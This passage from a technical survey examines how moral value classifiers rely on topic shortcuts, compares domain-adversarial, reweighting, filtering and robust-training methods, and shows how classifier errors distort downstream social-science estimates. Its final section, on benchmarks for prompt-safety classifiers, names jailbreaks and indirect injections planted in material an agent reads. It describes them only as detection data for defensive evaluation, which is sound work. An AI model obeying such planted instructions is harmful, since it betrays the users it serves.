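| Essays, 11 languages | Against a topic predictor | 61.9 | 60.4 |
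| Reddit, 10 languages | Standard | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| Reddit, 10 languages | Against a topic predictor | 48.8 | 22.9 |

Kumar and colleagues' method scored two points higher than the standard classifier on unseen essay questions, but almost three points lower on unrelated Reddit forums. They stress that it beat the other topic-removal methods they tried on Reddit, but the standard classifier beat all of them there.

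The method did reduce reliance on place names. Masking the 20 words most associated with each language lowered accuracy on familiar Reddit forums from 52.5% to 32.8% for the standard classifier, but only from 48.8% to 38.7% for the other. Masking also lowered the standard classifier's accuracy on the unrelated forums by almost 5 points, so place names were still useful there, presumably because Swedes, for example, mention Sweden more than other people do wherever they post.

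After training against the topic predictor, the classifier attended mostly to words like "the", "of" and "in", which foreign learners often misuse whatever they write about. Moral classification is a harder case for this method because the words most associated with a fairness label would include "justice" and "equal" as well as "march", and a log-odds score does not separate the moral words from the topic word. An encoder trained to hide all of them would lose much of what a moral classifier needs.

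### Domain-adversarial training for moral values

DAMF, the method in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, uses an adversary that predicts which corpus a text came from. The encoder is BERT. Instead of alternating between the networks, DAMF reverses the sign of the adversary's corrections before they reach BERT. Each training step therefore makes the adversary better at recognising the corpus and BERT's vector less useful for doing so. The full loss is

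L = L_MF + λ_rec L_rec + λ_trans L_trans − λ_D L_D.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| L_MF | The error in predicting the ten moral labels. Each positive example counts in proportion to how rare its label is |
| L_D | The adversary's error in predicting the corpus. The minus sign means that training pushes BERT to increase it |
| L_trans | ‖W − I‖², the difference between a layer W, which transforms BERT's vector, and a layer that leaves the vector unchanged |
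| L_rec | The error when another layer tries to reconstruct the vector that BERT would produce without the adversary |

The last two terms keep the adversary from erasing everything useful. L_MF weights each positive example by the ratio of negative to positive examples, which would be 33,414 / 1,573 ≈ 21 for degradation in the full MFTC.

The adversary is inactive for the first 15 of 60 passes through the data, so that the model can learn the moral labels first. After that its weight follows

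λ_D = 2 / (1 + e^(−γ*p*)) − 1,

where *p* is the number of passes since then, divided by 60. The researchers tried 0.1, 1 and 10 for γ, which bring the final weight to about 0.04, 0.36 and 1. The range is wide because an adversary that is too strong wipes out the moral information as well.

They used four corpora: the MFTC, tweets about COVID-19, tweets by members of the US Congress, and passages from news articles. They tested on each corpus after training on each of the seven possible combinations of the other three. The table shows the average F1 over those seven combinations, with each label weighted by its frequency. The dictionary method needs no training and gives each text the moral label whose word list the text most resembles.

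| Tested on | Dictionary | BERT | DAMF without label weights | Full DAMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFTC | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Congress | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| News | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

On the MFTC, BERT scored between 0.20 and 0.35 depending on its training data, and full DAMF scored between 0.26 and 0.43. DAMF beat the dictionary's 0.38 in only three of the seven combinations. The dictionary has an advantage on the MFTC because Hoover and colleagues selected most of its tweets with the same technique. But the dictionary also beat BERT on the news passages, where that explanation doesn't apply.

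Over all 28 tests, DAMF without label weights gained about 0.03 over BERT. Adding the weights, a standard correction for rare labels that is unrelated to hiding the source, gained another 0.06, about two-thirds of the total improvement. The researchers did not test BERT with only the weights added, so it is unclear how much the adversary helps when the weights are also used.

The results for each label show how the weights help. After training on COVID-19 tweets, the unweighted version correctly identified no Congress tweets for six of the ten labels. The weighted version found 97% of the tweets about authority, but only by giving that label to roughly 290 of the 370 test tweets, when only 36 deserved it. Giving every test tweet every label would score 0.28, higher than BERT's average of 0.24.

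Ordinary fine-tuning can fail in the same way. In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025), models trained on tweets detected only about 4% of the Reddit comments that express care and 1–2% of those that express authority. A lower cut-off might recover many of these comments. Until that is tested, the low recall is weak evidence of whether the models recognise moral language on Reddit.

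DAMF is also a limited test of whether such training reduces reliance on events. It needs unlabelled text from the target corpus during training, so it can't be ready before a new event begins. The moral classifier is given each text's corpus, so it can learn the label rates of its training corpora even if BERT's vector hides which corpus a text came from. DAMF also treats the whole MFTC as one domain, so nothing in the loss discourages BERT from recording whether a tweet is about a hurricane or a protest. The researchers acknowledge this last limitation and suggest separating the topics in future work.

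#### A comparison with label weights on both sides

*MoralBERT* gives a better estimate of the adversary's effect because both of its versions weight rare labels more heavily. One version trains normally on the pooled corpora, and the other adds an adversary and the two protective terms from DAMF. The corpora are six parts of the MFTC, Reddit comments, and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination.

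| Test | Pooled training | With the adversary | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New posts from all three sources | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Facebook, held out | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

These are average F1 scores on the posts that carry each label. Giving every Facebook post every label would score about 0.16, so both versions learned a little that transfers. The paper calls the adversary's gains on held-out sources marginal, and a difference of 0.02 is within the uncertainty of the individual scores.

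The gain on familiar sources is at least as large as the gain on Facebook, the unseen source. If the adversary worked by removing a shortcut, it should improve performance on Facebook but reduce it somewhat on the familiar sources, where the shortcut still works. This pattern suggests that the extra terms mainly make training more stable.

### What an adversary removes along with the topic

If an adversary succeeds completely, the vector has the same distribution in every domain, and so does any prediction based on it alone. The classifier then satisfies plain independence, which caps accuracy at 75% in the example of the protest and the storm. Real adversaries rarely succeed completely, which may be one reason they do little harm.

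DAMF's corpus indicator could, in principle, overcome this limit. An encoder could rank posts about the same event by how strongly they appeal to fairness. These ranks have the same distribution in both events, so the topic can't be inferred from them. A classifier that is given the event could then flag the top 60% of protest posts and the top 10% of storm posts. For a new event, however, it would have no labels for learning the right cut-off.

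Another option is to train the adversary separately on posts with the same label. This allows label rates to differ between domains, but it requires labels from every domain, including the new one, and it doesn't separate the topic from the judgement. Fairness posts about the protest might complain about the police, while those about the storm might complain about who received aid. An encoder that made the two groups indistinguishable would have to discard what each complaint is about. That would do no harm when a post says "this is unjust", but many posts convey the judgement only by describing what happened, and discarding the description would remove the evidence for their label.

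### Giving more weight to similar posts

Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022), in *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*, take nearly the opposite approach. They keep the topic information and use it to decide which training tweets matter most for the new event. A second network estimates the probability *w* that a tweet comes from the target event, and that probability multiplies the tweet's loss:

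L = α × L_domain + *w* × L_moral.

A tweet about police violence would then count for more than one about a hurricane when the target is a new protest. The idea comes from importance weighting, which uses labelled examples from a source S to estimate the average loss in a target T. The correct weight for a text *x* is

p_T(*x*) / p_S(*x*) = [P(T | *x*) / P(S | *x*)] × [P(S) / P(T)],

so it depends on the odds that the text comes from the target. Huang and colleagues use the probability itself, which is milder. A tweet with a 50% chance of coming from the target gets 2.5 times the weight of one with a 20% chance, where the exact formula would give it 4 times the weight. Either way, the method assumes that the same text would receive the same label in both events.

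They tested it on each of the MFTC's seven parts. The table shows F1, averaged over the parts.

| Network | Trained on the target event | Trained on the other six | Other six, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 65.3 | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| BERT | 71.2 | 75.6 | 77.4 |

Weighting helped on every event, by an average of 1.8 points for BERT and 4.5 for the older recurrent network. In another test on 500 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, it outperformed the unadapted networks by up to 5.3%.

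Training on the other six events beats training on the target event itself, the reverse of what Liscio and colleagues found on the same corpus. The difference probably comes from how the data was split. Huang and colleagues reserved 80% of the target tweets for testing, which leaves little local training data if the local model used the same test set. They also used the remaining 20%, about 680 to 1,000 labelled tweets per event, to choose their models' settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz would not accept this as a test on an unseen domain. Anyone with that many local labels could also train on them, as Liscio and colleagues did.

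Huang and colleagues also assume that events with similar language have similar moral values, which their own test does not support. Across pairs of events, the rank correlation was only 0.165 (p = 0.49). They call this a strong correlation in one place and a failed test in another, and the second description is correct. Weighting may help for another reason, such as giving more influence to tweets with familiar vocabulary.

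### Discarding easy examples

A researcher who doesn't know which shortcuts a dataset contains can try removing the examples that are suspiciously easy. AFLite, which *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) presents and analyses, trains simple linear classifiers on random portions of the data and tests them on the rest. It discards the examples that most of the classifiers label correctly, then repeats until the dataset reaches a chosen size. In the protest and storm example, it would tend to discard the fairness posts about the protest and the non-fairness posts about the storm, because the event alone is enough to classify them correctly. In the paper's experiments, models trained on the remaining data did substantially better on data from new domains.

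The DAMF experiments included BERT trained on filtered data. When BERT was trained on the MFTC, filtering removed half the tweets and raised F1 on all three other corpora, from 0.49 to 0.61 on COVID-19 tweets, from 0.30 to 0.35 on Congress tweets and from 0.13 to 0.17 on news. The 0.61 on COVID-19 tweets was higher than DAMF's 0.56. When BERT was trained on news, filtering lowered F1 on all three other corpora, including a drop from 0.32 to 0.23 on COVID-19 tweets. The researchers suspect that the filter removed relevant but noisy passages. Filtering may also have changed the label rates, which they do not report.

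In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) filtered the Founta tweets down to a third, holding the label rates fixed, and measured how strongly toxicity labels correlated with swear words. The correlation was 0.67 in both the full data and a random third, 0.60 after filtering with AFLite, and 0.58 after a related filter that keeps the examples that are hard for a trained model. Models trained on the filtered data wrongly flagged fewer harmless tweets that mention minority groups but improved little on harmless swearing. Zhou and colleagues conclude that weaker associations in the data do not necessarily produce a less biased model.

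They also tried a method for known shortcuts. It trains a full model alongside a small classifier that counts only trigger words, and combines their outputs. The small classifier already accounts for the trigger words, so the full model is less likely to relearn them. The researchers discard the small classifier after training. In the version aimed at swear words, accuracy on ordinary test tweets fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. The false alarm rate on harmless tweets mentioning minority groups rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, although the method was meant to reduce bias. Swear words are real evidence of toxicity as well as a shortcut, so suppressing them makes the classifier less accurate.

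Zhou and colleagues report that debiasing led to degenerate behaviour on the 2017 Davidson tweets. They attribute this to the use of a list of offensive terms to collect the tweets. If nearly every example contains a trigger word, a method that suppresses trigger words has few examples without one to learn from.

Training on corrected labels reduced dialect bias more than the debiasing methods did. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite African American English tweets in the majority dialect, and changed a "toxic" label if a classifier rated the rewritten tweet harmless. This was only a proof of concept with machine-made labels, but it addresses errors in the labels themselves, which no filter can fix.

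### Training for the worst group

Standard training minimises the average error, which allows a classifier to neglect a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group is currently worst:

min_θ max_g E[ℓ(θ) | group *g*],

where θ stands for the model's weights and ℓ for its error on one text. If the groups are combinations of event and label, the rule that flags every protest post is completely wrong on two of them, the harmless protest posts and the fairness posts about the storm. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, although its average accuracy is 75%.

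Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation from which the same final classifier is optimal in every domain. The practical version adds a penalty for each domain *e*:

Σ_e [ R_e(*f*) + λ (∂R_e(*s* × *f*) / ∂*s*)² ], evaluated at *s* = 1,

where R_e is the average error in domain *e*. The derivative is zero if making all the predictions stronger or weaker would not reduce the error there. A classifier that relies on "march" fails this test, because its predictions are too low for the protest and too high for the storm.

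But a good moral cue can fail this test too. Suppose that in both events a phrase appears in 80% of fairness posts and 10% of other posts. A post containing the phrase then has a 92% chance of appealing to fairness in the protest but a 47% chance in the storm, because fairness is rarer in the storm. Since no single prediction for the phrase is right in both events, invariant risk minimisation penalises imperfect moral cues whenever label rates differ, as they do throughout the MFTC.

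In WILDS, Koh and colleagues tested both methods on CivilComments, using the sixteen combinations of toxicity and identity described earlier. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 88.8 | 66.3 |
| Group DRO | 89.9 | 70.0 |
| Equal weight for toxic and harmless comments | 89.8 | 69.2 |

Group DRO raised the worst group's score by 14 points and lowered the average by about 2. Giving toxic and harmless comments equal total weight did almost as well without using information about identities. As with DAMF, most of the gain seems to come from correcting label rates.

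All sixteen groups also appear in the training data, so this tests fairness between known groups. A new event has no group in the training data for the method to protect. On coloured digits, where the test domain differed from the training domains, invariant risk minimisation lost its apparent advantage once Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stopped using the test domain to choose settings. Seven attempted fixes also failed on prompt classifiers in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

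### Editing the training texts

Counterfactually edited data reduce the correlation between event and label in the training set itself. An editor changes a post as little as possible so that its label changes, and both versions go into the training set. Rewriting all 1,000 posts in the running example would give each event 500 fairness posts and 500 others. The words that the editors changed would then predict the label, but the event and the word "march" would no longer do so.

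The edits can introduce their own bias. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained detectors of sexism and hate speech on edited examples. These detectors wrongly flagged more harmless uses of identity and gender terms than detectors trained on the original texts. The effect was strongest when editors had changed only the sexist or hateful part of a message, which can teach a detector to react to certain words and ignore their context. More varied edits reduced the problem.

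Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that editors usually make the easiest change, so a model can neglect legitimate cues that nobody edited. For example, if editors turn most fairness posts into neutral ones by deleting "unjust", the model has little reason to learn to recognize sarcasm or comparisons between groups. When a post's moral content is the event it describes, that content is also hard to remove without changing the topic, so editors face the same overlap between topic and moral content as the adversary.

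### Better methods or more varied data?

Newer moral value classifiers mostly add information instead of removing it. *ME2-BERT* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2025) trains BERT with extra signals about the events and emotions in a text, and reports average relative gains of up to 35% over earlier methods on unseen domains (a 35% gain would raise an F1 of 0.30 to about 0.41, for example). CHARM adds a cooperation dictionary, hate speech labels and passages that annotators highlighted. Fu and Rizoiu cite DAMF and ME2-BERT as attempts to improve transfer, but don't compare CHARM with either.

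Their experiments do allow a rough comparison of components and data. On the four outside datasets in English, the complete model has an average AUC of about 0.82, which drops to 0.74 without the three added components. Removing only the tweets lowers it to 0.66, only the news sentences to 0.68, and only the Reddit comments to 0.56. At face value, losing any one of these large corpora hurts performance more than losing all three components. The real difference is probably smaller, since CHARM also did badly on familiar sources when one of these corpora was missing.

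The cooperation dictionary, which Fu and Rizoiu call the strongest aid to transfer, has mixed effects. Removing it lowered AUC from 0.87 to 0.80 on debate arguments but raised it from 0.77 to 0.79 on everyday rules of conduct. Removing it also lowered F1 on those rules from 0.46 to 0.41, so the dictionary may have improved the cut-offs there more than the ranking.

The DAMF experiments suggest that the choice of training data matters more than the amount. On COVID-19 tweets, plain BERT scored 0.32 after training on news, 0.49 after training on the MFTC and 0.57 after training on Congress tweets, by far the smallest of the three corpora. Training on all three lowered the score to 0.49. The 0.25 spread between training sets is much larger than the average gain of 0.10 from using full DAMF instead of BERT. Full DAMF scored 0.61 on the pooled data, so its main benefit may be that poorly matched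 corpora lower its score less.

*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) found that training on more examples of the same kind did not improve moral foundation classification on new examples from one collection of everyday norms, and improved it only marginally on another. The paper argues that generalising is unusually hard in this task because very different situations share a label. For example, throwing a child out of his own birthday party falls under authority.

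Labelling a few hundred examples from the new event seems a better use of a limited budget than adversarial training. In Liscio and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred such labels closed about three-quarters of the gap to a model trained on everything, whereas adversarial training in *MoralBERT* gained only 0.02 on Facebook. Weighting rare labels takes almost no effort and is worth doing first. When nobody can label the new event in time, the evidence favours training on several dissimilar events and adjusting the cut-offs, with a special loss function as an option.

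## How do topic-dependent errors distort research that uses a classifier's output?

Researchers who run a moral value classifier on millions of posts usually want to know whether one event provoked more moral language than another, or whether moral language predicts donations or violence. If the classifier makes different errors on different topics, its output can show a difference or correlation where none exists.

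### A gap between two identical events

Suppose that 30% of the posts about an election and 30% of the posts about a flood are moral. A classifier trained mostly on political arguments catches 85% of the moral posts about the election and wrongly flags 15% of the others. It catches only 55% of the moral posts about the flood and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Election | Flood |
|---|---|---|
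| Moral posts flagged, as a share of all posts | 30% × 85% = 25.5% | 30% × 55% = 16.5% |
| Other posts flagged, as a share of all posts | 70% × 15% = 10.5% | 70% × 5% = 3.5% |
| Share reported as moral | 36% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 83% |

The researcher would report a gap of 16 percentage points that does not exist. Accuracy is almost the same for both events, so comparing it would not reveal the error. Collecting more posts only makes the false result look more certain. With 10,000 posts per event, the usual 95% interval for the gap runs from about 15 to 17 points.

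A small labelled sample from each event can fix this. Suppose people label 200 random posts about each, and the sample happens to match the true rates exactly:

| | Election | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, flagged | 51 | 33 |
| Moral, missed | 9 | 27 |
| Not moral, flagged | 21 | 7 |
| Not moral, not flagged | 119 | 133 |

If *p* is the true share of moral posts, *s* the share of them that the classifier catches and *a* its false-alarm rate, it flags a share *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*a* of all posts. Solving for *p* gives

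*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

This is (0.36 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 30% for the election and (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.55 − 0.05) = 30% for the flood.

The error rates have to come from the event being measured, because correcting with rates from a validation set that mixes events can be worse than not correcting at all. Averaged over both events, the classifier catches 70% of moral posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. With those rates, the formula puts the share of moral posts at 43% for the election and 17% for the flood, which widens the false gap from 16 points to 27.

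Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, apply the same correction to a suspected cause that only a classifier can detect. Their example is the effect of smoking on lung cancer, adjusted for age, when the only record of smoking is in doctors' notes. The classifier's errors may depend on both age and cancer, so they correct each combination of confounder *c* and outcome *y* separately:

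P(*A* = 1, *c*, *y*) = [(1 − δ) *q*₁ − δ *q*₀] / (1 − ε − δ).

Here *A* = 1 means that the patient smokes. Of all patients, *q*₁ is the share who have that combination and whom the classifier labels smokers, and *q*₀ is the share who have it and whom the classifier labels non-smokers. The formula is correct if ε is the share of smokers the classifier misses and δ is the share of non-smokers it wrongly flags. The paper's printed definitions reverse these conditional probabilities, which would change the election's 30% to 45%.

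In tests on simulated data and Yelp reviews, the corrected estimates fluctuated enormously. On the simulated data, where the classifier was nearly perfect, ignoring its errors worked better than correcting for them. The estimates fluctuate because the correction divides by *s* − *a*, which can be small. If a classifier flags 25% of moral posts and 15% of others, *s* − *a* is only 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in *q* becomes an error of ten points in the corrected estimate. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) found that a more accurate classifier does not necessarily produce a smaller error in the causal estimate.

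### Correcting the total instead of the error rates

A steadier approach estimates how far off the classifier's total is, without dividing by anything small. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for means, quantiles and regression coefficients. For a simple proportion, the estimate is

*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) + (1/*n*) Σ [*y*ⱼ − *h*(*x*ⱼ)],

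where *h* is the classifier's answer (1 or 0) and *y* the human label. The first sum covers the *N* unlabelled posts and the second the *n* labelled ones. In the election sample, the classifier missed 9 moral posts and wrongly flagged 21 others, so the correction is (9 − 21) / 200 = −6 points, and 36% becomes 30%. For the flood, it is (27 − 7) / 200 = +10 points, and 20% becomes 30%.

A researcher could also ignore the classifier and count the labels. In each sample, 60 of the 200 posts are moral, which gives an estimate of 30% with a standard error of 3.2 points. Using the classifier as well lowers the standard error to 2.7 points for the election and 2.8 for the flood, about the same benefit as labelling 60 to 90 more posts per event. The estimated gap between the events is then zero, give or take 8 points. This is much less precise than the uncorrected result, but the uncorrected result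 was wrong.

The method assumes nothing about the classifier, but it does assume that the labelled posts are representative of the posts under study. Better predictions give narrower intervals. If no classifier exists yet, some of the labels must be used to train one. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) trains on some of the labels, uses the rest for correction, and rotates which labels serve each purpose. In its tests, this gave narrower and more stable intervals.

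Social scientists usually want a regression, for example of moral language on an author's party and age. For this purpose, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose design-based supervised learning, which gives every text a corrected score:

*Ỹ* = *ĝ* + (*R*/π) × (*Y* − *ĝ*).

*Y* is the expert's label, and *ĝ* is a prediction of it from the classifier's output and anything else known about the text. *R* is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher picks that text for labelling. With 200 labels for 10,000 posts, π is 0.02, so each error found in the sample counts 50 times. If *ĝ* is the classifier's yes or no, the election scores total 3,600 + 50 × (9 − 21) = 3,000, and the flood scores total 2,000 + 50 × (27 − 7) = 3,000. The researcher then runs the regression on these scores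 as if they were labels.

The guarantee requires π to be known and above zero for every text. A researcher may therefore label flagged posts more often than others, as long as the sampling probabilities are recorded. But the method cannot cover an event whose posts are written after the experts finish labelling. It also relies on the experts being right. If different people label the election and the flood, the correction will reproduce any difference in how they label.

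In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate led to 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common each class was in existing datasets, using labels from the language model Flan-UL2 and 100 expert labels. Three of the tasks are close to the subject here:

| | Misinformation | Toxicity | Hate (six classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
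| Accuracy of the model's labels | 78% | 57% | 36% |
| Bias without correction (points) | 9.0 | 34.8 | 9.8 |
| 95% intervals containing the truth, uncorrected | 0.6% | 0% | 17.4% |
| The same, corrected | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| Typical error using expert labels only (points) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Typical error, corrected (points) | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The correction removed nearly all the bias in each task. For toxicity and hate, though, its estimates were hardly more precise than those from the 100 expert labels alone.

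### Comparing texts on the same topic

Accurate labels are not enough to answer a causal question. Suppose moral posts attract more replies than other posts. A police killing may prompt both moral language and long discussions, so the topic could explain the whole correlation. The text of the posts is useful here because researchers can use it to identify the topic, which is the confounder.

Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, review studies that use text to measure and adjust for confounders. One study examined how drinking affects students' academic success, using the Twitter accounts of more than 63,000 students. The researchers had no demographic data, so they compared students whose earlier posts were similar. Researchers generally draw a causal graph, measure the confounder with a dictionary, classifier or topic model, and then adjust for it, for instance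 with the back-door formula that Landeiro and Culotta built into a classifier.

Measuring the text in more detail does not always improve the adjustment, because it leaves fewer comparable texts. The adjustment needs overlap, meaning that every kind of text must have some chance of occurring both with and without the suspected cause. Keith and colleagues also warn against adjusting for all available text without human checks, because nobody could then diagnose the errors.

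Matching makes such checks easy, since a person can read the paired texts. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (2020), used it to study how censorship affects social media users in China:

1. Fit a topic model to the posts, with censorship as one of its inputs.
2. Record how much of each post belongs to each topic.
3. Score how strongly a post's words predict censorship beyond what its topics predict.
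4. Pair censored posts with uncensored ones that are similar on both measures, and compare what happens to their authors afterwards.

They also matched on posting date and on the users' earlier posting and censorship. Both text measures are necessary because matching on topics alone could pair a protest march with a holiday parade, and matching on the probability of censorship alone could pair a protest with pornography. Censored users were more likely to be censored again, but they did not post less. When they tested the method on 3,201 articles about international relations, they found a citation gap between female and male authors similar to the one in an earlier study that used hand-coded topics.

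*Matching with Text Data* (2018) uses matching across thirteen news sources to separate how they cover a story from which stories they choose. A comparison of moral framing between newspapers would need the same step. Matching on topic should also reduce the effect of classifier errors, because the classifier's error rates are probably similar for texts on the same topic. Matching can't help researchers compare the topics themselves, such as the election and the flood.

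Roberts and colleagues advise against matching on text written after the treatment. If censorship changes what people write about, comparing only users with similar later posts would hide part of its effect.

### Measuring the effect of moral language

The hardest case is when the suspected cause is a property of the text. Testing whether moral framing makes posts spread requires comparing moral and non-moral posts that are otherwise alike. But if researchers match posts using a numerical summary of the text that captures topic, the summary will usually capture moral words too, so no moral post will resemble a non-moral one.

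Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, work out how quickly overlap disappears. Let *e* be the probability that a text has the property of interest, given its summary, and *R* the lowest error rate at which any classifier could guess the property from that summary. Then for any margin α,

P(α ≤ *e* ≤ 1 − α) ≤ *R*/α.

This holds because each text in that range has an expected error of at least α. If the summary predicts the property with an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of texts have a probability between 10% and 90%, and the rest have almost no comparable texts.

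Their remedy is to mask the words that define the property before building the summary. In a study of positive and negative reviews, they would mask "loved" and "hated" but not "book" and "movie". With a topic model, they delete the words. With a language model, they replace them with a blank marker during training, which preserves word order, and then apply the trained model to the full text. Deletion, unlike replacement, is guaranteed to preserve overlap if the remaining text reveals nothing about the property beyond what the confounders do.

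They tested deletion on simulated documents with a true effect of 0.5, weighting each document by its estimated probability of having the property.

| Summary used for adjustment | Bias | Texts with a probability below 10% or above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | – |
| Full text | 0.090 | 99.98% |
| Masked text | 0.009 | 1.7% |
| Full text, with every linear trace of the property erased | 0.110 | Almost none |

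Erasing every trace restores overlap but is no better than making no adjustment, because it also removes the topics that need adjusting for.

The language-model version left more bias when confounding was strong. On real Amazon reviews with simulated yes-or-no outcomes, masking cut the bias from 0.15 to 0.03 under weak confounding and from 0.23 to 0.10 under strong confounding.

Neubrander and colleagues also studied 8,000 complaints about financial companies to see whether hedged wording affects the chance of a timely response. Without adjustment, hedged complaints got timely responses 3.3 percentage points less often than confident ones. With masking, the difference was 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from 3.5 points less often to 2.3 points more often. They conclude that hedging has no effect, but the interval includes the unadjusted figure, so the data do not rule out an effect of that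 size.

Moral framing is harder to mask than hedging or sentiment because no word list defines it. Masking "unjust" doesn't remove the judgements that posts convey only by describing what happened. Masking "justice" could also remove the name of a campaign, which is part of the topic. Neubrander and colleagues acknowledge that their method is restricted to word lists and that it may mask words the adjustment needs.

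### Moral tweets and violence in Baltimore

In *Moralization in Social Networks and the Emergence of Violence during Protests*, Mooijman, Hoover and three colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on 4,800 hand-labelled tweets and ran it on 18 million tweets from cities with protests over Freddie Gray's death. Of the 27 days covered, 4 had violent protests, 11 had peaceful ones and 12 had none. On violent days, the number of tweets it classified as moral was 1.88 times as high as on days without protests (95% interval 1.3 to 2.8), although the total number of tweets was only 8% higher. Peaceful protests had no clear effect.

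The network's cross-validated accuracy on the labelled tweets was 89%. That figure does not show whether the network made the same errors on violent days as on quiet ones. The study counted moral tweets separately for each foundation, and the average count was about 8,200 a day out of roughly 670,000 tweets, or 1.2%. If the false-alarm rate for each foundation rose by one percentage point on violent days, it could produce the whole increase.

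The false-alarm rate could plausibly have risen during riots, because people tweet about riots as they happen and the network's inputs included the share of words that match a moral dictionary, which lists words such as "kill" and "law". But nobody has shown that it did rise, and the true increase in moral language could be as large as the study reports.

Mooijman and Hoover also found that an increase of one standard deviation in moral tweets (on a logarithmic scale) over four hours predicted 27% more arrests in the next hour. Moral tweets predicted later arrests (p = 0.0002), and arrests predicted later moral tweets (p = 0.04). A classifier that labeled talk of clashes as moral could also produce this pattern, because arrests follow violence after a delay. Mooijman and Hoover call the results suggestive, citing noisy data and the short period.

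Labelling more of the existing tweets could settle the question about the daily counts. The network flags so few tweets that a random sample of 200 would contain only two or three flagged for a typical foundation. Design-based supervised learning lets researchers label a larger share of flagged tweets than of unflagged ones, on both violent and other days. The method was not designed for the analysis of arrests, where moral language is the predictor instead of the outcome.

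The paper's three experiments do not depend on the classifier. Participants who saw a protest as a moral issue found violence at the protest more acceptable, though in two experiments this held only when they had been told that most people shared their views. These results support the broader theory, but they concern attitudes rather than violent acts.

### Replacing word counts with Mformer

Nguyen and colleagues repeated earlier studies with Mformer in place of a moral dictionary, and several conclusions changed. One of these studies had used a dictionary of about 2,000 words on more than 100,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. In posts about family and marriage, every moral foundation except fairness was prominent when measured with the dictionary, but only loyalty was prominent when measured with Mformer. The results differed for most of the study's 47 topics.

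Part of the difference comes from a topic error in the dictionary, which lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care. A post about someone's parents scores higher on these foundations whatever the author says about them. Mformer did not show this bias.

Another study had found no link between moral foundations and people's stance on Donald Trump in a collection of political tweets. Nguyen and colleagues found links for authority, care and loyalty when they used Mformer. They suspect that the other study missed these links because it used a dictionary, and a short tweet often contains none of the dictionary's words.

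These comparisons show that the published conclusions depended on the measuring tool, but not that the new conclusions are right. The evidence for Mformer is its higher accuracy on other datasets, and a classifier can rank texts well overall while making different errors on the two sides of a dispute. For example, in Mformer's output, the odds of a sanctity appeal were about 3.4 times as high among opponents of legal abortion as among supporters. Opponents may well appeal to sanctity more often, as earlier survey research suggests. But if they also mention religion more often and Mformer treats religious vocabulary as a sign of sanctity, its output would exaggerate the gap.

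The choice of cut-off also limits the results. For the political tweets, Nguyen and colleagues counted the 20% with the highest scores for each foundation as expressing it. This sets each foundation's overall frequency at 20%, so they can compare groups of tweets but cannot measure how often people appeal to sanctity, for example.

They also analysed 2,135 disputed threads on r/AmItheAsshole, and in 53% of them at least one foundation was significantly associated with whether commenters blamed the author. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one such association by chance in about 23% of threads, so 53% is too high an estimate of how often moral foundations explain the disagreement. Hand-labelling a few hundred comments, drawn at random from each side, would show how much of the remainder arises because Mformer makes different errors on the two sides.

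## How do held-out tests change conclusions about safety classifiers for language models?

Developers of safety classifiers usually pool public datasets, many of which contain only one kind of prompt. AdvBench, for example, contains only harmful requests, and Dolly contains only ordinary instructions. A classifier that recognises the source of such a prompt can therefore infer its label. Source predicts label less reliably in the MFTC, since even its Davidson part includes some moral tweets.

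*When Benchmarks Lie* measures how much this inflates test scores. Its author, Max Fomin of the security vendor Zenity, pooled about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), indirect injections (instructions planted in emails or other material that an AI agent reads) and attempts to extract a password. After merging two of the datasets, Fomin had six with only malicious prompts, five with only harmless ones and six with both.

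The dataset sizes and label rates are enough to build a baseline that classifies prompts only by which dataset they come from. Giving every prompt the more common label in its dataset is right 90% of the time, compared with 53% for labeling every prompt harmless. Scoring each prompt by its dataset's share of malicious prompts gives an AUC of 0.97. These scores can't separate malicious from harmless prompts within a dataset, but this barely lowers the pooled AUC, because only 2% of the pairs of malicious and harmless prompts used to calculate it come from the same dataset.

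### Holding out each dataset in turn

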